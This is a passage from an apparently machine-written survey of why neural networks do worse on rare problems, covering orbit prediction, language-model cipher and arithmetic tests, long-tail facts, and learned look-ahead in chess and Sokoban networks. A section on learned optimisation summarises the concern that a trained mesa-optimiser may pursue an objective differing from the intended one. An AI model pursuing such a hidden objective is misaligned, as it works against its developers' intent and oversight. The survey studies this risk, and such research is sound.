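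One objection is that an orbit around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, since a light planet and a heavy one would follow the same path. The force depends on that mass, which the simple method received directly but the network could not have learned from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by including two force values from each test system in the further training. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal both masses. That network's predictions still produced a wrong formula, *m*₁ divided by e^*r*.

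Large language models also did badly on a smaller version of the test, although their training text must have included Newton's law. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, received 450 positions from each of five orbits, with the force at ten of them. The instructions did not say that these values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor.

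#### An ellipse instead of a force

Predicting a planet's orbit accurately does not require the force law. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move along ellipses decades before Newton explained why. For one planet and a fixed star, the shape of the ellipse and the planet's timing along it determine every future position. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits with Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pull on each other, so ellipses could account for all the training data.

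In half of the training sequences, the observations were six months apart. The Earth travels halfway round its orbit in that time, so a network using Newton's law would have to take many small steps within one forward pass. A network could avoid these steps by using the orbit's elliptical shape, a shortcut much like those for the automata in the previous section. But Vafa and colleagues report similar results with a single fixed interval, so the mixture of intervals cannot be the whole explanation.

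*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) also traces the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. Nothing in the input shows that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, just as nothing in a token for 436 shows its last digit. Liu and colleagues found that the original network's representations of the tokens captured spatial position only roughly. The best straight-line fit to the coordinates had an *R*² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. They argue that these representations were too imprecise for the network to calculate distances accurately.

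That argument is incomplete, because a network that predicts positions so accurately must represent them well somewhere. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a better map could exist that a linear fit would miss.

They also tested what improves the map, using simple waves instead of orbits. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, its remaining error followed the curve

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 · *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

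On this curve, 16 times as many bins require about 25 times as much data for an equally good map. Lengthening each token's representation helped only up to about 8 numbers. With 7,000 bins, 768 numbers per token were no better than 32, but reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. This part of the failure therefore depended much more on the input format and the amount of data than on the size of the representation.

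Liu and colleagues then gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first its forecasts drifted, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the positions during training taught it to correct small errors. It then forecast orbits more accurately than the best token-based version at every amount of data they tested.

Even this network did not represent forces precisely until they limited the number of past positions it could use.

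| Positions available | Fit to the force (*R*²) | Fit to the shape of the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network had enough information to fit an ellipse to the orbit when it was given 100 positions, but with only two it had to work out how the planet was accelerating. Limiting access to the past ruled out an alternative solution, as it did for the memoryless controllers of Zaremba and colleagues.

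The result is less of a discovery than it may appear. The forecasting formula above gives the next position as a simple combination of the last two positions and the force, so a network that receives only two positions almost has to calculate something like the force. The simulated star also had the same mass in every system, so the network could not have learned how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test in which Vafa and colleagues looked for a formula across many solar systems.

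The networks with longer histories also made better forecasts, so the training loss favoured the ellipse. For a single planet around a star, the ellipse is as general a solution as the force law, but it would fail if a second planet pulled the first off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect a network that uses forces to cope better with such unfamiliar cases, but describe this as speculation.

#### Other training signals

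In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the token-based method and a network of almost the same size, but also trained it to predict the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved the network's forecasts, even though it did not use the extra prediction when making them. In another version, they added a component that compares the positions and movements of pairs of bodies. This also improved the forecasts and increased the number of parameters by about 1%.

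The effect was large in Christou and colleagues' pendulum experiments. Two networks inferred a pendulum's state from a pair of images and forecast its next 400 steps. One repeatedly predicted features of the next image, while the other learned an energy function and used the equations of mechanics to calculate the motion. The typical error in the angle was 0.88 radians for the first and 0.22 for the second. With friction, the errors were 1.13 and 0.04. The second network's design already included the form of the equations, so the network did not learn mechanics from the data alone.

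*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) tests the effect of size more clearly. It uses an artificial world in which some moves reverse others, so a network could infer moves it has never seen from those it has. Transformers with 0.33 million to 5.6 million parameters learned every move in the training data but got at most 0.4% of the unseen moves right, no better than chance. Larger worlds and longer training did not help. When the largest of these networks was trained with a different method on the same world and paths, it scored 97%, so it had enough capacity for the general solution that it had not learned with ordinary next-step training.

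### More parameters or more varied data

The gap to Stockfish in ordinary chess is the only failure above that clearly shrinks as networks grow. Positions from real games resemble the training data, and the exact solution takes too long to compute, so a larger network can keep learning more useful patterns. Limited capacity may also hurt play on unusual boards and route planning on unusual maps, but the evidence there comes mainly from changing the data or the design.

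More varied data helped with clustered cities and maps of different sizes. It probably helped in Othello too, and it partly protected KataGo against ring-shaped groups. In the orbit experiments, the network needed a different input format and something that favoured learning forces over fitting ellipses. A wider range of single-planet orbits would not provide this, but systems in which planets noticeably disturb each other might.

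When capacity is limited, training on a more varied mix of problems makes a network less accurate on the common ones. In the earlier example with two problems and 3 bits, training on an even mix instead of a nine-to-one mix would reduce the error on the rare problem from 0.375 to 0.125, but raise the error on the common one from 0.042 to 0.125. With 10 bits, the same switch would change neither error by more than 0.002. A larger network can therefore train on a broader range of problems while losing less accuracy on the common ones.

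## Language models and how common a problem is

Researchers who train a chess network can inspect its training positions, but few outsiders have seen the training text of the largest language models. Researchers therefore usually estimate how common a problem is in that text by counting how often it appears in a large public sample of web pages.

### What a fixed rule predicts

Many language tasks have a fixed rule. In a shift cipher, for example, the writer moves every letter the same number of places forward in the alphabet, and the reader moves them back. The rule is as simple for a shift of 2 as for a shift of 3, and it works for any sentence. A model that applied such a rule exactly would be as accurate on rare tasks, inputs and answers as on common ones. A model that does better on common versions than on equally difficult rare ones is relying at least partly on the statistics of its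 training text.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted three effects of training language models mainly to predict the next word of internet text. Models should do better on common tasks, because they have seen more examples of them. They should also do better when the correct answer is probable text. The probability of the input should matter too, but less, because it only affects how much practice a model has had with those words.

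The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) is proportional to P(input | answer) · P(answer).

If only one answer fits the input, P(input | answer) is zero for all the others, and P(answer) makes no difference. But a network rarely rules out any answer completely. McCoy and colleagues give the example of a coded sentence about people building a bridge "of their owl". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's reading of the code favours "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, while "own" is 1,000 times more likely than "owl" to end such a sentence. The odds are then 50 to 1 in favour of "own". A person who sometimes misread letters should make the same choice, and would usually be right.

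### Ciphers, acronyms and sorting

McCoy and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eleven tasks. To vary how probable the text was, they started with 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words of the second.

Three of the 25 possible shift ciphers are common on the web. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with each of the 22 rarer shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. Its wrong answers were often fluent sentences. Given a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not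 prepared for the apocalypse yet."

GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in the sample of web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample.

Other tasks showed the same pattern.

| Task | Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming acronyms | First letters | Second letters | 76% | 3% |
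| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | Reverse order | 80% | 32% |
| Writing in Pig Latin | Words end in "-ay" | Words end in "-uv" | 39% | 13% |
| Calculating a formula | 9/5 · *x* + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 7/5 · *x* + 31 | 33% | 0% |

Sorting numbers serves as a control for sorting alphabetically. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mention ascending and descending numerical order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing the order is probably not what made reverse alphabetical sorting difficult.

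GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was more probable text. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but 13% of shuffled ones. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was not. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. GPT-4 encoded 21% of ordinary sentences and 11% of improbable ones.

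These failures are poor evidence of limited capacity. A table giving the result of every shift for every letter has 650 entries and takes about 3,000 bits, or fewer than 1,000 parameters at 3.6 bits each. As with addition, the control steps add only a fixed amount to this. In a separate test, GPT-4 could also spell nearly every word, so it had access to the letters. Training most likely put little pressure on it to extend what it did for three common shifts to the other 22.

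### Familiar tasks with one condition changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took eleven tasks that language models did well and changed one of the usual conditions in each. One task was to add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. Addition in base 9 works the way children learn at school, except that the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine, so 27 + 35 is 63.

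The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in 2023.

| Base | Immediate answer | With written steps | With written steps and 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. Familiarity therefore mattered more than closeness. To check that the model had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the next whole number after a given one. It was right 90% of the time in base 9.

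Worked examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, yet they raised accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% (last column). The network already had the capacity to carry out most of the procedure, but did not do so reliably without examples. A shortage of capacity could still account for part of the remaining gap.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not make the versions equally difficult. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 has an extra digit to learn. Those differences seem far too small to explain a fall from 100% to 23%. However, models that did better under ordinary conditions usually did better under the changed ones too, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that some of the skill transfers.

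### New numbers in school problems

A model may also do well on a familiar question because the question and its answer were in its training text. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) checked for this using GSM8K, a popular public test of school arithmetic. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The numbers stayed in similar ranges, so the calculations were about as hard as before.

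For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the scores on the new versions. For others, such as GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, the difference was negligible. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some original questions had leaked into the training text. However, all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would have scored higher on them even without a leak.

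Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much each model's score varied between versions. The best and worst of the 50 sets differed by more than 12 percentage points for one model and by about 15 for another. Chance alone could produce gaps this large, which weakens the evidence. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, chance would produce a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 sets of 100 questions.

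In a further test, which is harder to dismiss, Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each problem a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell for every model, in the worst case by more than 65%. For many models, it fell almost as much when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark.

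School exercises seldom contain a number that the pupil should ignore, so "use every number" is a good heuristic for them. The heuristic is part of a distribution-specific solution, and it fails when a problem includes an irrelevant number. A model that has learned such a solution could still solve every version of an ordinary problem with new numbers, so changing the numbers is a limited test of whether the model has learned the general solution.

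### Rare facts

A model can't work out where a poet was born from a rule. It has to store the fact, so how often the fact appears in the training text should matter however the model was trained. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this effect in models whose training text is public. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is approximate because only about 60% of the documents they sampled and read contained information relevant to the question.

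The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare questions are simply harder. People who could read the necessary background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, so rare questions are not harder in themselves. Models given the right paragraph from Wikipedia showed the same trend. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model without the documents for selected questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents themselves raised accuracy.

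The BLOOM models, which range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of text. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest was over four times as accurate as the smallest. Accuracy on rare questions also rose with size, but so slowly that, if the trend continued, matching people would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵.)

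This result does not directly measure limited storage. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest BLOOM model could store about 350 billion bits, or 25 times Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. It also has to store other text and other languages, so storage may still be tight. But such models usually read their training text only about once, so a fact that appears in ten documents is presented about ten times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, even 100 presentations were too few to fill a model's capacity. The larger BLOOM models may have done better mostly because they learned more from each presentation. Kandpal and colleagues mention extra passes through the text as a possible remedy, but they did not test it.

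### Models trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 some of the earlier tasks and found that the large gaps between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from first letters and 99.9% of the time from second letters.

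Scores so close to 100% left little room for differences to show, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tests harder. o1 was again clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse order when every word in the list began with the letter *i*. A shift of 12 was as easy as a shift of 13 when the hidden sentence was ordinary, but harder when it was improbable. The model also used far more tokens to form the rare kind of acronym than the common kind, even though it got almost all of both right.

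On the shift cipher, o1 still did better when the answer was more probable, with an accuracy of 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable. This 45-point gap is slightly wider than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although o1 was much more accurate at both ends. Decoding one letter at a time takes only a short written step per letter, so a lack of computation is unlikely to explain the gap. McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations. A model that writes by predicting probable text may drift towards such text at every step. It may also favour the most plausible answer when it compares several lines of reasoning.

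#### A dispute over long puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3, on puzzles of increasing size. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models delay this collapse but meet the same fundamental limits.

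One of the puzzles is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rule for solving it is short, but *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. If a model makes the right move 99.9% of the time, it has a 36% chance of solving the 10-disk puzzle without a mistake and almost no chance of solving the 15-disk one. A score that counts only perfect solutions would therefore fall to nearly zero for 15 disks, even if the model had learned the rule.

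*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out long answers, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. One of its authors credits Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing, but readers can check the arguments, and some are plainly right. At ten tokens per move, writing out the solution to a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would take more than 300,000 tokens, and models should not lose points for failing to solve impossible puzzles. The comment adds that the number of moves in a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. A five-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 31 moves that follow mechanically from a rule, whereas a river-crossing puzzle may take only 11 trips but require a search to find them.

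The objections do not show that the models would have succeeded without these obstacles. An inability to carry out a long procedure reliably is also a limitation, even if it is not a failure to understand the rule. Neither side's evidence settles how much the models' success depended on how common a problem was, because the experiment varied the size of the puzzles, and larger puzzles have longer solutions and appear less often in text. A better test would keep the size fixed and compare a famous puzzle with an unfamiliar one that has the same moves under different names.

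#### Newer models

All these scores come from models of 2025 or earlier, so they aren't estimates of what current models can do. The comparisons by McCoy and colleagues stop at o1-preview. Tests of more recent models, such as the arithmetic tests of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 described above, show that some still make mistakes on simple problems. But these tests don't compare common and rare problems of equal difficulty, so they don't show how much of the remaining error comes from how rare a problem is.

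### Four causes of the same errors

A language model may score worse on rare problems for at least four reasons. It may lack the capacity to handle them as well as the common ones. It may have enough capacity but have seen too few examples of them. It may be unsure of the input and choose the more likely answer. Or it may have seen the common test questions in training, which inflates its score on those. Changes to the experiment affect these causes differently.

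| Cause | Larger model, same training text | More examples of rare problems, same model size | New versions of familiar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Rare problems improve | Rare problems improve, common ones get worse | Little change |
| Too few examples | Rare problems may improve | Rare problems improve at little cost | Little change |
| Preference for likely answers | Improves if the model becomes surer of the input | Improves if the model becomes surer of the input | Little change |
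| Test questions seen in training | The false advantage may grow | Little change in the false advantage | Accuracy falls |

The most important of these tests varies the model's size while keeping the training text the same, but it is not enough by itself, because a larger model can store more and may also learn more from each example. To separate these effects, researchers have to vary both the model's size and how many times each example is presented, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with invented biographies. The BLOOM comparison varied only size, so it can't separate them for real facts.

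For tasks with a rule, comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 does little to show the effect of capacity, because OpenAI has not published their sizes or training text. Dasgupta's networks with two and eight hidden units are a much clearer case. A similar experiment with language models could add common and rare ciphers to the training text and train models of several sizes for different lengths of time. If only the small models still failed on the rare ciphers after many examples, that would point to limited capacity. If more examples fixed the failure at every size without making other tasks worse, the cause would be too few examples.

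The preference for likely answers needs a different test because it can improve a model's average accuracy. Without it, the model would misread some garbled input that it now guesses correctly. The fault is the uncertainty that lets this preference affect the answer, and that uncertainty may come from limited capacity or too little practice. Researchers could ask the model to copy out each decoded letter before reading the sentence. If the letters were right but the sentence was wrong, the model would have replaced a correct reading with a likelier one.

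Changing the test questions can reveal leaked answers, but the results are easy to misread. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply the performance of eight open models fell after small changes to the inputs of 19 programming tests. StarCoder's sensitivity score reached 0.8 on one test, while QwenCoder's stayed below 0.4 on most. The two models have similar numbers of parameters, so the difference presumably comes from their training or design. Defects4J and CVEFixes, two collections of software faults that many researchers suspected had leaked, had unexpectedly low scores.

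Djiré and colleagues point out that a sharp fall in accuracy can mean that the model had memorised the question or that it had never learned enough to handle the changed one. A small fall is also ambiguous, because the model might still give the memorised answer despite a few altered characters, or its accuracy on the original might already be too low to fall much. The low scores therefore make a leak less likely for those two collections but do not rule it out.

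### Writing, advice and research

Nobody knows an exact rule, like the one for a shift cipher, for giving good advice or choosing a promising research question. A procedure that worked for everyone would have to predict the consequences of many choices in circumstances the model only partly knows. Even if such a procedure existed, it would probably take far too many steps for one forward pass, as perfect chess does. A model can only combine heuristics, so limited capacity should favour those that suit the most common kinds of request.

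The training text also matters for a reason unrelated to capacity. A model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce what people usually write. If most published advice on a question recommends the same course, the model's best prediction is that same advice, whether or not it suits the person asking. Similarly, in the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, a perfect list of the training tasks had a lower loss than the general method. Later training on human judgements can change the target, but people make those judgements about some collection of requests, and the mix of requests can matter in the same way.

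However, open-ended tasks often have many acceptable answers. There are hundreds of ways to write a good letter of complaint, but only one correct way to decode a sentence. The allocation formula gives the severity of an error as much weight as the frequency of the problem. A crude heuristic may therefore do nearly as well as an expert on many rare requests, even though no exact rule is available. The effect of rarity should be strongest where the usual answer is harmful in an unusual case, such as standard medical advice for a patient with a rare condition.

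Two of the tasks Wu and colleagues used come close to open-ended work. In one, models wrote programs for an imaginary language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. On problems where this matters, GPT-4's first program was correct 40.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary Python. In the other, GPT-4 wrote code to draw objects upright or turned. When it wrote out its steps, human judges recognised 86% of the upright drawings but only about half of the turned ones. Wu and colleagues noticed that the turned drawings were often simpler or worse even when GPT-4 had turned them correctly.

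The drawing results also show how hard such work is to score. For objects with a normal way up, such as houses, the judges' verdict counted only if the drawing had the required orientation. Orientation did not matter for other objects. When the model had to turn an object by 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 21.3% for objects with a normal way up, but only from 76.2% to 69.8% for the others. The stricter scoring explains some of that difference, and the model's familiarity with upright houses probably explains some too.

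Most writing and advice can't be checked the way a program can, by running it. Human judges may prefer conventional answers because they are used to them, and a model used as a judge may have learned the same preference from similar text. It is also hard to count how common a situation is when people describe it in many ways, or to find a rare request that is no harder than a common one. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that existing tests tend to hide what happens on rare material. An average over typical requests hides it because the rare ones barely affect the result.

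Researchers could use matched pairs of prompts, such as the same landlord-tenant dispute under the laws of a large country and a small one, with the full text of the relevant law in each. Lawyers would first confirm that the two cases were equally difficult, then grade the advice without knowing which model had produced it. If a model still did worse for the small country, missing information about its law could not be the reason. Repeating the test with models of several sizes trained on the same text would show whether the difference shrank as capacity grew.

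## Search and extra computation as an alternative to stored heuristics

A network with too little capacity to store good answers to every problem could instead store a method for finding them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that training can produce such a method even if nobody designs it. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimiser. Their main concern is that a mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the intended one, but they also discuss which conditions favour search over stored heuristics.

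One of those conditions is pressure towards short descriptions. Suppose the route through a long maze passes 10,000 forks with two branches each. Recording the route takes 10,000 bits, whereas a path-finding program might take a few thousand and would work on any maze. Hubinger and colleagues point out that, if this pressure is strong enough, training on a single maze could therefore produce a general path-finder.

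### How much search is worth learning

Variety in the problems also favours search. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one candidate out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Suppose there are *N* kinds of environment, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training supplies *P* bits in total. It can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits to whatever problem the network faces, and divide the rest among the *N* kinds as specialised tuning. Each kind then benefits from

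(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* bits,

and the best *x* is the one that makes this total largest, provided that *f*(*x*) is no more than *P*.

One more bit of search adds 1 to the total for every kind and reduces the tuning by about *f*′(*x*)/*N*, so more search is worthwhile as long as the next bit uses less than *N* bits of training. Suppose, for example, that *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*².

| Kinds of environment | Bits from search | Bits from tuning, per kind | Total | Total without search |
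|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

When there are only a few kinds of problem, search hardly matters. As the number of kinds, *N*, grows, the amount of tuning for each kind shrinks towards zero, but search contributes as much as before because the network can apply all of it to the current problem.

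Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. An important one here is that the model maximises the lowest performance across all kinds of problem, so how often each kind occurs has no effect. Ordinary training instead minimises an average loss. If one kind out of 1,000 made up 99% of the problems, training could put most of its tuning into that kind, and search would help much less than the last row suggests. The case for search therefore depends on how evenly the problems are spread across kinds, as well as on how many kinds there are.

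The fixed quantity *P* is also training effort, not network size. Hubinger and colleagues discuss size separately. They expect a small network to favour search because it has to compress its behaviour, but they also expect a large one to make search more likely, because it can represent more procedures and training is then more likely to find one that searches. In the earlier invented example, too, the effect of size did not run in one direction, since the exact solver helped only at intermediate sizes.

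### Objections to the argument

A search algorithm can have a short description but take too long to run. Hubinger and colleagues account for this by noting that *x* has a maximum, set by the computation available to the trained network. They expect a penalty on description length to favour search and a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out during training. A single forward pass imposes a very strict time limit. They also note that developers typically use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours stored heuristics.

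However, search can take far fewer steps than checking every complete plan. Someone planning a long rail journey can choose a few main cities first, then look up trains between them. A path-finding algorithm can estimate the distance to a maze's exit by measuring in a straight line through the walls, and explore the most promising directions first. These methods depend on guidance that suits the environment. Straight-line distance is useful on most road maps, but can lead the search in the wrong direction in a maze full of long detours.

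It is also disputed whether gradient descent, the usual training method, favours short descriptions at all. Supporters argue that a solution that needs few parameters leaves the others free to vary, so many parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to arrive at one of them. Critics answer that weight decay favours a small sum of squared parameters, which is not the same as a short program. They add that if most parameters were free, it should be easy to shrink a trained model to a small fraction of its size. Supporters reply that the free directions need not line up with individual parameters, so a network could have many of them and still be hard to shrink.

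Even if a compact search procedure would lower the loss, training may not reach it. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, and a partly formed search procedure may not improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues list this among the obstacles to learning search. These arguments don't settle whether networks learn to search, so the better evidence comes from examining the internals of trained networks.

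### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues thought a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Networks now play strong chess in a single pass, as described above, so researchers can check whether these networks have learned such a search.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network from Leela Chess Zero without the search that the program normally combines it with. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not, since simple heuristics are less likely to be enough for those. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a puzzle is the starting player's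 second.

To find out where the network keeps information, researchers made a small change to the board that spoiled the solution. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its internal state for one square with the state from the changed board. If the output shifted, the network was using information held at that square. Doing this in a late layer to the square where the third move lands would typically reduce a 50% probability on the correct first move to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square would reduce it only to about 37%.

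They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the single attention value that links those squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million values, greatly weakened the network's output for the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a simple model to predict the third move's landing square from the network's internal state. It was correct 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used an untrained network.

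*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to later moves. The fifth move had a measurable effect in most types of puzzle. The seventh move, the player's fourth, appeared to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, because the internal state predicted it only weakly. Cruz also found signs that the network considers alternatives. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other.

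The network may have learned several look-ahead routines for common tactical patterns rather than one procedure that applies everywhere. The component that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. It mattered less in other types of position, and some components behaved differently when checkmate was near. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, so their results don't show how much the network relies on look-ahead in ordinary play.

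#### Solutions that the network finds and discards

A correct calculation inside the network does not guarantee a correct move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and measured the playing strength of these choices. The rating was 1117 after 12 of the 15 layers and 2268 after all 15.

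In many puzzles a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using much the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The signs of look-ahead were somewhat weaker in the forgotten puzzles but still present. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them and ended in checkmate in almost half. In 68.3%, the network played a quiet move instead of the correct one. A separate output of the network estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of cases it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move played.

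Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. When they pushed the network's internal state away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Giving up material is a mistake in most positions, so a preference against it lowers the average loss even though the network then misses some winning combinations. GPT-4 made a similar error when it decoded a cipher into a more probable sentence than the one that had been encoded.

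It is unknown whether limited capacity causes these errors. A larger network might learn more exactly when to rely on its calculation, but Sandmann and colleagues studied only one network size. They found that the training objective would have put almost all its weight on the correct move, so the errors come from what the network learned from that objective.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several research groups have examined a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state from one move to the next.

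Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple models to predict from this state which way the network would later push a box off each square. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. Changing the stored route changed the network's actions.

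Plans in Sokoban reach much further ahead than in chess. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Sokoban has no opponent to disrupt a plan. The network can also keep improving a stored plan as it moves, whereas the chess network starts again in every position.

Extra computation improved the network's plans. When Taufeeque and colleagues showed it the opening position for six extra steps before it could move, its success rate rose by 4.7%. Without the extra steps, it often walked in a circle at the start of a level, even though every step carried a penalty. The extra steps removed about three quarters of these early circles, so most of them probably served to give the network more time to compute.

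Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method. For each direction, the network keeps a grid of numbers showing how strongly it predicts that it will push a box that way from each square. One set of weights extends a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the route until the route disappears. Where two routes compete for a box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the values stored in these grids at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those in the remaining grids cut it by 10.5%.

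Taufeeque and colleagues reached different conclusions in two papers about whether this is search. In the earlier paper, they found no sign that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best, though they expressed low confidence in that conclusion. In the later one, they treated the strength of a route as a kind of score and concluded that the network is a mesa-optimiser. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The network compares partial routes, but it doesn't measure their length, and it tends to take the shorter one only because that one connects first.

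This method fits the argument of Hubinger and colleagues fairly well. The network has only 1.29 million parameters and was trained on 900,000 different levels, far too many for it to store a full solution to each. But its designers built it to apply the same weights to every square and to repeat its layers, so the experiments don't show that an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same levels, would find a planning method by itself.

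### Running the same layers again

Repeating layers lets a network perform more sequential steps without adding parameters, which separates the two parts of capacity. Running a block of layers ten times gives ten times as many sequential steps as running it once. If a route can grow by one square per round at each end, extending it by 50 squares takes 50 rounds from one end or 25 from both ends at once. With separate layers, each round would need its own copy of the weights.

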